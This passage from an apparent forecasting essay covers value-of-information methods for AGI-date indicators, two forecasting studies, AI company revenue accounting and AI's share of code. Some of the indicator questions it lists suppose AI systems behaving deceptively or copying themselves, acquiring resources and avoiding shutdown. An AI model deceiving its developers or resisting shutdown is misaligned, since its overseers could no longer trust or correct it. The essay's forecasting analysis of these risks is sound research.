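2. For "no", KL = 0.297 × log2(0.297/0.25) + 0.703 × log2(0.703/0.75) = 0.008.
3. VOI = 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.042 bits.
4. The entropy of a 25% probability is 0.811 bits, so the indicator achieves about 5% of the maximum.

A "yes" would be strong evidence against U, because it is about five times as likely if U is false as if U is true. The indicator still scores only 5%, because the forecaster expects a "no" four times out of five, and a "no" would barely change their estimate of U.

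It is safer to compare percentages than raw figures, because the base of the logarithm cancels out of the percentage but changes the raw figure. The institute's published VOIs use base 10, so anyone comparing them with a figure in bits has to multiply them by 3.3. The code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* also uses base 10, although its notes give the unit as bits.

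That post calculates VOI as mutual information, which measures how far two events are from being independent. The result is the same if the forecaster's answers are consistent with each other.

### Using VOI for an AGI date

These formulas need a yes-or-no event, but a headline date is a year. Restating U as "AGI, under a stated definition, exists before year Y" solves this.

The hypothetical forecaster in the previous section gave AGI by 2035 a 10% chance, but their answers about coding uplift (a 30% chance of passing 4x, with AGI at 25% if it did and 8% if it did not) implied 13%. The indicator's score depends heavily on how the forecaster handles this inconsistency:

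| How the forecaster settles it | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|
| Raises the overall chance to 13% | 6% |
| Leaves all four answers as they are | 9% |
| Keeps 10% overall and lowers the "no" answer to 3.6% | 15% |

*The promise of conditional forecasting* does not correct such inconsistencies, so its score mixes what the forecaster learned from thinking about the question with what they would learn from its answer. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c) and calculated P(U|¬c) from them, as in the last row. This guarantees consistency, but they did not ask participants whether they agreed with the calculated figure.

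Some combinations of probabilities are contradictory. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance cannot also give the indicator a 50% chance of resolving "yes" and AGI a 30% chance if it does. The last two figures imply a 15% chance that both will happen, which is higher than the 10% chance given to AGI. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often made this mistake at first, so their survey checked for it and asked people to revise their answers.

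The choice of Y can decide whether an indicator looks useful. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance before 2030 and a 90% chance before 2050. An indicator with a 50% chance of occurring would move the 2030 figure to either 50% or 10% but leave the 2050 figure at 90%. It scores 17% of the maximum for 2030 and zero for 2050. When comparing two forecasters, a year between their headline dates is a sensible first choice, and repeating the calculation with two or three different years will show whether an indicator affects only part of the range. Another option is to divide the future into several periods, ask for a probability for each, and add up the KL terms.

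The forecaster also has to know whether "if the answer is yes" refers only to the event's direct effects or to everything the event would imply. A law that slows AI development would, by itself, delay AGI. But news that a government had passed such a law might suggest that AI had become alarmingly capable, which could make an early date more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that their question allowed both readings, although most participants seemed to use the second. Because an indicator is evidence, the question should specify the second reading.

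### Value of discrimination

VOD measures how much closer two forecasters should expect to be once an indicator has resolved. For forecasters A and B, the steps are:

1. Measure their present disagreement about U. Take the score B would gain by adopting A's probability if A were right, and add the score A would gain by adopting B's if B were right. In symbols, D = KL(A ‖ B) + KL(B ‖ A), where A and B stand for their probabilities of U.
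2. Calculate D again with the probabilities they would hold after a "yes", and once more with those they would hold after a "no".
3. Find a compromise probability for the indicator. Convert each forecaster's P(c) to odds, multiply the two, take the square root, and convert the result back to a probability.
4. Use the compromise probability to average the "yes" and "no" disagreements.
5. Subtract this average from the present disagreement. The result is the VOD, and dividing it by the present disagreement gives a percentage.

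For a yes-or-no event, step 1 simplifies to the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds. A negative VOD means the forecasters should expect to end up further apart.

An indicator can have a high VOI for both forecasters without reducing their disagreement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an early forecaster gives AGI before 2036 a 60% chance and a late forecaster gives it 10%. One indicator they consider is whether a large expansion of chip production goes ahead, which both give a 50% chance. The other is the coding question, which the early forecaster expects to resolve "yes" and the late one "no".

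| | Chip production | Coding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster's chance of "yes" | 50% | 80% |
| Early forecaster's AGI probability after "yes" / "no" | 80% / 40% | 70% / 20% |
| Early forecaster's VOI, share of maximum | 12.8% | 12.5% |
| Late forecaster's chance of "yes" | 50% | 20% |
| Late forecaster's AGI probability after "yes" / "no" | 18% / 2% | 30% / 5% |
| Late forecaster's VOI, share of maximum | 12.4% | 13.6% |
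| Gap after "yes" / "no", in percentage points | 62 / 38 | 40 / 15 |
| VOD, share of present disagreement | −20% | +65% |

Each forecaster would learn about as much from one indicator as from the other. But the coding question would reduce the gap between them from 50 points to an average of 27.5, while chip production would leave the average gap at 50.

This follows from a general rule that VOD cannot be positive when two forecasters agree on the probability of an indicator and each gives consistent answers. Neither can expect the indicator to raise or lower their forecast on average, since they would already have changed it. Because they also agree on how likely each outcome is, they cannot expect their forecasts to move closer together on average. The logarithmic measure makes VOD slightly negative when the gap between their forecasts varies by outcome, because it gives extra weight to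 wide gaps.

An indicator can therefore be very informative for each forecaster even if they all give it the same probability, but it shouldn't then be expected to reduce their disagreement about AGI. To narrow that gap, an indicator must be one whose probability they disagree about, and the forecaster who thinks AGI before year Y is more likely should usually also give a higher probability to the answer that points toward it.

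### What the conditional trees study found

McCaslin and colleagues used VOI to rate the questions from their 24 interviews, with extinction caused by AI by 2100 as U. Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute forecasting each of the 75 questions. The team then chose a shorter list, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question in it. Finally, the team compared 13 interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

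Among the questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2040 and 2070, the ratio was 11, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance.

The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions, because the team had filtered them partly for value of information (VOI), which forecasting sites do not try to maximise. The interview questions' VOI was also low, despite being nine times higher. For 2030, they averaged about 1.2% of the maximum, while the popular questions averaged about 0.1%.

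| Question resolving by 2030 | Superforecasters' average, share of maximum VOI | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at fairly low cost | 1.37% | 0.18% |
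| After a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a top lab's AI behaved deceptively | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| Popular question: AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI buys goods and services autonomously on a large scale | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The top score depends heavily on one superforecaster, for whom that question scored 25% of the maximum. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that question, the interview questions would have been about six or seven times as informative as the popular ones.

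"Deep learning revenue" came second among the superforecasters' 2030 questions. On average they gave it a 33% chance and would have been 2.5 times as worried if it came true. But only seven of them rated it, and it drops to fifth after adjustment for raters who generally give high or low scores. It came fourth of seven among the experts. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, so the result supports including revenue from company accounts in a set of indicators, but not ranking it above the others.

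The snap forecasts were a poor filter, at least for the experts. Experts had too little time to rate all 75 questions, so five people who knew their views well made the snap forecasts for them. The experts later ranked the question about autonomous purchases second for 2030, though the team had picked it at random from the bottom half of the list.

The experts also found later questions much more informative. Questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for 2030 questions. Superforecasters showed no clear difference between the two groups.

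### What the adversarial collaboration found

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their views. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023 with 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. U was an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

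Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. The participants debated on a forum and in video calls, and they and the organisers produced about 250 ideas for indicators. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and prepared four for forecasts of about an hour.

The debate changed the forecasts little. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, and several participants attributed their change to events outside the project. This is not unusual for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published their project in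 *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

One of the best indicators for 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this indicator's VOD with two participants under assumed names. Blake, a sceptic, gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance, and Yael, from the concerned group, gave it 22.9%, a difference of 22.7 percentage points.

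- Blake saw a 15% chance of a "yes" and Yael 31.5%, for a compromise of about 22%.
- After a "yes", Blake would say 0.22% and Yael 30.5%, a gap of about 30 points.
- After a "no", Blake would say just under 0.2% and Yael 19.4%, a gap of about 19 points.

The VOD is 5.35% of their present disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and say that the indicator should close 1.2 points of it. Averaging the two gaps directly gives a reduction of about one point.

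Blake's forecast hardly changes in either case. The gap narrows because a "no" would reassure Yael, and the compromise probability of a "no" is higher than her own. The same indicator, in its ten-minute or one-hour version, was the best available for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

The most informative 2030 question for the concerned group was expected to increase disagreement. It asked whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. Its VOI was 2.4% of the maximum for the median concerned participant, but its median VOD was −10%. The concerned group gave a "yes" a 20% chance and would have been much less worried after one. Sceptics gave it 3% and would not have changed their forecasts. The compromise probability of a "yes" is therefore about 8%, so the VOD mostly reflects the effect of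 a "no", which would make the concerned group more worried and widen the gap.

Near-term economic effects were weak indicators. One question was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030, and its median VOI was zero in both groups. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that the United States had grown that fast in the 1980s and late 1990s without advanced AI. The two groups nearly agreed on the "AI coding" question, to which the concerned group gave a 65% chance and the sceptics 70%. Its median VOD was slightly negative, as the general rule would suggest.

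### How far the results apply to AGI dates

Both studies are small. In the conditional trees study, only four to six experts rated each question. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed this out when a reader asked why experts associated a warning event with higher risk, since such an event might frighten governments into acting and so lower the risk. With so few experts, one person's view of how governments would react can change whether the average links the event to higher or lower risk.

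The forecasts may also be unstable. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up survey in early 2024, almost entirely because two of them raised their estimates. None of the rated questions had resolved in the meantime. The rise was larger than most of the changes participants predicted they would make in response to an indicator.

Participants may also have imagined different events when they answered the same question. A concerned participant asked to suppose that an AI had resisted shutdown might picture it fighting off governments, while a sceptic might picture a laboratory test that only technically met the question's wording. The recorded forecasts would then exaggerate how differently the two would react to the same news.

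The biggest difference is the distant event being forecast. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would happen afterward, and their best indicators concerned dangerous behaviour and the control of AI. An indicator such as economic growth could be useless for that dispute and still help predict when AGI will arrive.

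The percentages may well be higher for AGI dates. An indicator that resolves in 2027 is much closer in time to "AGI before 2035" than to "extinction before 2100", with fewer steps in between. The experts' preference for later questions also suggests this. The same formulas apply to AGI dates, but the indicators may rank differently. Nobody in either study rated indicators against an AGI date, so anyone building a set would have to collect new forecasts.

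### Can one indicator settle a large disagreement?

Even good questions might have produced these weak results. The Forecasting Research Institute argues that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement: "If such a question existed, they would already disagree less."

Such a question is mathematically possible. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who gives extinction a 1% chance, and Bob, who gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise. Learning the answer to the growth question would remove 99% of their disagreement. However, Alice gives explosive growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so they disagree as sharply about the next few years as they do about extinction in the long run.

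An indicator is therefore decisive only if two people disagree strongly about what will happen soon and agree on what the outcome would mean. The first condition often fails. In an earlier forecasting tournament run by the institute, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI progress while remaining far apart on extinction. The institute points out that when people disagree about the near term, they can compare evidence and narrow the gap before the question resolves.

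This objection is weaker for AGI dates. The early and late forecasts in the previous section implied coding uplifts of 6.3x and 2.7x in August 2027, a large disagreement about something less than a year away. If both forecasters think coding uplift determines the date, the result should bring their forecasts much closer together. The objection is stronger when the late forecaster doubts that automated AI research leads to AGI at all, because then the second condition fails.

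A forecaster who expects AGI to come late should also expect large upward revisions to be unlikely. Someone who gives AGI before 2035 a 10% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 20% chance of ever raising it to 50%, since 20% of 50% is already 10%. For them, most results will bring small changes and a few will bring large ones. It makes sense to keep a separate list of unlikely events that would change their mind, even though each has a low VOI. For example, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave only about a 0.25% chance that AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but this would have raised their median risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%.

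Several indicators together could be more informative than one, but their VOIs can't simply be added. For example, if two questions would always get the same answer, asking both is no more informative than asking one. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations of indicators, so we can't tell from their study how much of the disagreement all the indicators together would have removed.

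McCaslin and colleagues asked their superforecasters about every combination of four highly rated questions. On average, the superforecasters would be 10.7 times as worried about extinction if all four events happened and 0.3 times as worried if none did. Four questions have 16 combinations, which a forecaster can work through, but ten questions have 1,024. With a larger set, it is more practical to group the indicators that are likely to move together, choose one from each group, and ask about combinations of those.

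## AI company revenue

Revenue is the easiest of the four main indicators to check, because companies have to report it to investors and it is measured in dollars rather than by employees' guesses about their own speed. A question about revenue also came second among the superforecasters' 2030 questions in the conditional trees study. But two people who predict "$100 billion of AI revenue" may mean very different things by it, so one can be right while the other is wrong by a factor of ten.

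### What a revenue prediction has to specify

A company's recognised revenue is what it enters in its accounts for a period that has ended. Its annualised revenue, or run-rate, is its latest sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage charges by 13, multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the two, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026). The result was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic recognised $17 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. When sales grow this fast, the annualised figure is far above what the company has earned in any actual twelve months.

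Revenue indicators also need a rule for counting sales through partners. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense (gross revenue). For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the share it keeps (net revenue). Both methods comply with American accounting rules, but the gap can be large. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills wrote in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the figure was $50 billion under OpenAI's own method, and that the higher number was an attempt to match Anthropic's method. Converting Anthropic's revenue to net would cut it by only 6–10%, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

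The forecaster must also choose between tracking one company's revenue and tracking a total. A single company can grow by taking customers from a rival, which has little to do with how good AI is. Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2025 while the company was catching up with OpenAI. For this reason, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, adds the two companies' revenues together.

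Including cloud and chip companies raises the total but risks counting the same money twice. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Some of that money came from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI had already recorded it as its own revenue. The research firm Exponential View tries to remove such duplicates, and You and Bye cite its estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026.

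These choices can reverse a conclusion. Under Kokotajlo's thresholds, a fourfold rise in AI revenue in 2026 would point to an earlier AGI date and a twofold rise to a later one. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose more than fourfold, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $131 billion in the autumn. For the whole industry, a summary of Exponential View's *The State of the AI Economy* gives $110 billion in 2025 and $175 billion in 2026, only 1.6 times as much. The $175 billion is a total for 2026 in the summary, but You and Bye treat it as an annualised figure for June, so even specialists can confuse the two measures.

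### The $100 billion prediction in *Situational Awareness*

The best-known revenue prediction in this field comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay in which Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI was plausible by 2027. He describes AI revenue as "plausibly hitting a $100B annual run rate for companies like Google or Microsoft" by about 2026. In another passage, he suggests that "a big tech company" will reach that level from AI "products and API" (an API gives other companies' software paid access to the AI) in the middle of 2026.

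Aschenbrenner based his calculation on a different kind of company, OpenAI, whose annualised revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between August 2023 and February 2024. He supposed that revenue would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and keep doubling every six months, an extrapolation he called very naive. Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so revenue would actually reach $100 billion in the autumn of 2026. He added in a note that revenue might lag because companies would have to do a lot of tedious work to fit early models into their routines.

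A scorecard posted in June 2026, two years after the essay, found revenue well behind this prediction. It cited annualised revenue of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic, and a March estimate of $60 billion as the most generous figure available. Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion for the two companies combined by July.

Part of the difference is that the scorecard's figures were months old. You and Bye put the two companies at about $55 billion at the end of March and $105 billion by August. If growth between those dates was steady, the total at the end of June was about $90 billion. The rest of the difference depends on whose revenue counts:

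| Whose revenue counts | Amount | "$100 billion by mid-2026" |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI sales, except to OpenAI | Roughly $10 billion in the year to June | Missed by a factor of ten |
| All of Microsoft's AI sales | Roughly $34 billion in the year to June | Missed by a factor of three |
| The largest AI developer, Anthropic | $65 billion annualised at the end of July | Missed by about a third |
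| OpenAI and Anthropic together | About $90 billion annualised at the end of June | Missed by a few weeks |
| The whole generative AI industry | About $175 billion annualised in June | Passed easily |

The Microsoft amounts are rough. They combine the $24.1 billion with an estimate that OpenAI supplies about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). They also cover a full year, so Microsoft's annualised revenue in June was probably higher, but is unlikely to have been three times as high.

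The total also depends on the accounting method. If Anthropic used net revenue, the August figure would fall from $105 billion to between $98.5 billion and $101 billion, and it would be unclear whether the total had passed the threshold.

Aschenbrenner named big technology companies, so on his literal wording the prediction failed for Microsoft. The scorecard probably reached the right verdict, but it used figures for AI developers, which he didn't mention. His trend of doubling every six months, or fourfold growth a year, did better than his choice of company. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 7.5-fold a year in the first part of 2026. For checking the reasoning behind his AGI date, this growth matters more than which companies earned the revenue.

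### Revenue at the end of 2026

| | Annualised revenue | Recognised revenue, July–September 2026 | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (gross) | $81 billion on 31 October | $17 billion | About 45% |
| OpenAI (net) | About $50 billion at the end of November | $10 billion | Nearly 50% |

Anthropic's figures come from its IPO filing, except for the growth rate. The company gave that shortly before the filing, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. OpenAI gave its third-quarter figure to investors, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

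Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). But growth slowed during the year (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The published totals imply revenue of about $4.6 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so second-quarter revenue was about 2.5 times that of the first, while third-quarter revenue was less than 1.5 times that of the second.

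The slowdown looks sharper in annualised revenue than in recognised revenue. At 45% a quarter, recognised revenue would grow 4.4-fold in a year. Annualised revenue rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of 2.4-fold a year. Recognised revenue shows changes later because each figure averages a whole quarter, and rapid growth in late spring still raises the summer average.

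Revenue growth was uneven even within the last three months. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October alone, a rate that would multiply it almost fivefold in a year if sustained. This fits Mowshowitz's guess in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that growth would pick up again in the fourth quarter. Anthropic warns investors that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had not grown for two months and was nearly 20% below the company's own projections for the quarter.

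A forecaster can justify very different revenue estimates for next year from the same accounts. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimates Anthropic's revenue for next year at about $82 billion if the third-quarter slowdown continues, and at $193 billion using the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the filing.

### Using revenue to date the Automated Coder

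The AI Futures Project's revenue anchor uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. So far, the leading developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

Revenue at index score E = revenue today × 10^((E − score today) / 15)

The team guesses the revenue of a company with an Automated Coder and finds the index score that matches it. The forecast date is when the index reaches that score. Because revenue is based on the index rather than the calendar, the forecast changes with other parts of the model. For example, the index and revenue both rise more slowly if data centre construction slows, and faster if AI speeds up AI research.

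In August, the index was rising by about 15 points a year, so the formula implies tenfold annual revenue growth, which matches Anthropic's record over several years. The team did not expect this pace to last, so its median forecast was five- to sevenfold annual growth. At that growth rate, if the index keeps gaining 15 points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue would take 18 to 21 points rather than 15.

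Starting from $65 billion at the end of July, this assumption of five- to sevenfold annual growth implies $97–106 billion at the end of October. Anthropic reported $81 billion. Three months is too short to reject the assumption, especially since growth was much stronger in October than in August and September. But anyone using the assumption today should start from $81 billion and explain why they expect growth to speed up again.

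The team's guess about the revenue of a company with an Automated Coder is hard to test, but an error in it has a limited effect on the forecast date. Suppose the guess is $1 trillion a year and the true figure is $2 trillion. Revenue growing five to seven times a year would cover the difference in four or five months. At 2.4 times a year, it would take more than nine months.

### How long can this growth last?

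Revenue cannot grow fivefold a year for long, because the world economy is not big enough. The time left is:

Years = log(share of world output × world output / revenue today) / log(annual growth factor)

The table applies this to Anthropic, starting from $81 billion at the end of October 2026 and holding world output constant at $100 trillion a year. If world output were 20% higher, each date would be at most two and a half months later.

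| Annual growth | Revenue equals 1% of world output ($1 trillion) | Revenue equals 10% ($10 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 7x | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| 5x | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| 3x | February 2029 | March 2031 |
| 2.4x | September 2029 | April 2032 |

At the anchor's assumed rates, a single company's revenue would equal a tenth of world output, or about $10 trillion, in 2029, and all of it in 2030 or 2031. Aschenbrenner puts the wages of the world's white-collar workers at tens of trillions of dollars a year, so revenue of $10 trillion is conceivable only if AI does a large part of their work. Growth this fast must either slow before the end of the decade or transform the economy. You and Bye reach a similar conclusion assuming slower growth. If revenue triples each year, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would match the size of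 today's world economy in about six years.

The percentages somewhat overstate AI's share of the economy, because world output counts only the value each company adds, while revenue also includes the money a company pays its suppliers for chips, servers and electricity.

You and Bye give two possible explanations for the rapid revenue growth of 2026. It may be a single burst, caused by coding agents becoming good enough for professional use in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern after it released ChatGPT, rising from $28 million in 2022 to $1 billion annualised in 2023, then growing only threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each new level of ability may open another market, causing repeated bursts. Revenue could also rise for a while without any new ability, as more companies adopt existing models. A year of strong revenue growth is therefore better evidence about the models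 of a year or two ago than about progress since then.

### What moves revenue apart from capability

Falling prices are the biggest complication. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If customers kept buying the same work at the lower price, revenue would drop by 92% a year. Revenue has risen instead because customers buy far more, and because many move to newer models that cost more.

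*The State of the AI Economy* finds that each 10% price cut raises usage by 12–18%. One such cut therefore raises revenue by 1–6%. About 24 cuts would lower the price 13-fold and, if customers responded the same way each time, leave revenue at 1.2 to 4.3 times its starting level. Cheaper AI alone could then explain very little of a year's growth or most of it. This calculation extrapolates far from a finding about small price changes, and average prices fall more slowly than the price of a fixed level of performance. Still, flat revenue would not prove that AI had stopped improving, because the same spending could be buying several times as much work.

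Computing capacity limits how much a company can sell. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third after spending $5 billion on short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also use more compute than its other products. A company that is short of chips has to turn customers away or take capacity from research, and its revenue then reflects its chip supply more than demand. A company could also raise this year's revenue by moving chips from research to customers, which would slow the progress that the indicator is supposed to track.

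Net profit is no substitute for revenue. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Mowshowitz explains that a rise in the value of Anthropic's shares increased the loss, because the company had to revalue notes it had issued to investors.

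**Circular financing** can create revenue without outside customers. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the investor's servers. The cloud company can then report $10 billion of AI revenue that came from its own investment. Counting only developers' revenue avoids most of this problem, but some of their customers are start-ups spending investors' money. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Bank of England had called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* includes the objection that an investment bubble, or useful but narrow AI, could explain the growth in revenue just as well as the approach of AGI.

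**A market downturn** can reduce revenue by cutting customers' budgets and making it harder for developers to pay for compute. Technology shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, and The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November alone. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Anthropic would be exposed if demand weakened, because its compute contracts run for years while its customers can leave at any time. By then Anthropic had committed to spending about $900 billion on compute.

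OpenAI's two flat months overlapped with the fall in share prices, but competition may explain them better, since Anthropic grew by $10 billion in October. On the strong scaling view, a long downturn would still delay AGI, because companies that cannot raise money will buy less compute. A drop in revenue caused by a crash would therefore be evidence for a later date, even though it had nothing to do with what the models can do.

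### A revenue question for 2027

If Anthropic's shares begin trading, it will have to publish its recognised revenue every quarter, which gives a better source than annualised figures leaked to reporters. Growth of five times a year would take its third-quarter revenue from $17 billion in 2026 to $85 billion in 2027, and growth of 2.4 times would take it to about $41 billion. A threshold near $60 billion is about equally far from both in ratio terms:

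> Will Anthropic report recognised revenue of at least $60 billion for July to September 2027 in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission? Only filings made by 31 December 2027 count. If Anthropic no longer records sales through cloud partners in full, the question uses the company's published gross figure, or is void if there isn't one.

The answer could be "yes" because Anthropic had won customers from OpenAI, or "no" because it had run out of chips. A second question about the two companies' combined revenue would reveal the first case, if it specified the accounting method for each. To identify the second, the forecaster could record in advance how much compute Anthropic expects to buy. Its filing lists $70.7 billion in commitments due in the 12 months to September 2027. Fivefold growth from October 2026 would produce roughly $200 billion in revenue over a year, so Anthropic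 would need either much more capacity than it has booked for that period or far more revenue per dollar of compute.

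## The share of code written by AI

The share of code that AI writes looks like a more direct sign of progress toward an Automated Coder than revenue, which also depends on a company's prices and chip supply. Company heads often quote the share, but they do not all count the same thing, and it can approach 100% while people still do much of the work.

### What the percentages count

Programmers at a company usually work on a shared codebase. Adding a change to it is called merging, and normally a colleague reviews the change first. "Share of code written by AI" can refer to at least four quantities:

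- **Merged lines at one company.** The company counts the lines that enter its codebase and works out how many came from AI. Scripts that someone runs once and throws away are left out.
- **Accepted suggestions.** A code editor proposes the next few lines, and the company counts those the programmer accepts. If the programmer accepts 100 lines and then deletes 60, the count is still 100.
- **Commits on public sites.** A commit is a saved set of changes. A one-line fix counts as much as 5,000 new lines.
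- **All code across the industry.** Nobody measures this directly, so estimates rely on surveys.

Estimates can differ even within one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before the release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. TechSpot reported that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, put the share at "90%-plus". Anthropic explains that its leaders' estimates include scripts and experimental code. It considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that ordinary software generated automatically. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a report on Anthropic's October IPO filing, gives 90% for "Claude's code", which may not mean all of the company's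 code.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts Google's share at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports the same figure alongside a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar. The lowest figure in circulation comes from METR (2026) and covers only one tool on GitHub, where programmers keep most public code.

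| Whose code | What counts as AI's | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged lines | Lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| "Claude's code" | Code that Claude wrote | October 2026 | 90% |
| Google, new code | Code that AI generated and engineers approved | April 2026 | 75% |
| Sonar's respondents, committed code | Code that AI generated or "significantly assisted", by their own estimate | 2025 | 42% on average |
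| GitHub, commits | Commits by Claude Code | February 2026 | About 4% |

The 4% figure is probably far out of date. According to Anthropic, GitHub received about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, roughly 14 times the 2025 weekly average. If people were still making commits at the 2025 rate, they would account for only about 7% of the new total. Some of the other 93% comes from new users and ordinary automation, but a 14-fold rise is hard to explain without coding agents.

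### Amodei's 90% prediction

Answering a question about jobs on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which means between 10 June and 10 September 2025. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and judge whether its design was secure.

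Amodei did not specify whose code would count, and Fortune (2025) reported the prediction as 90% of "all the code produced", which suggests the whole industry. On that reading, the prediction failed badly. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share of all code would have to be more than twice the estimate for the prediction to be correct.

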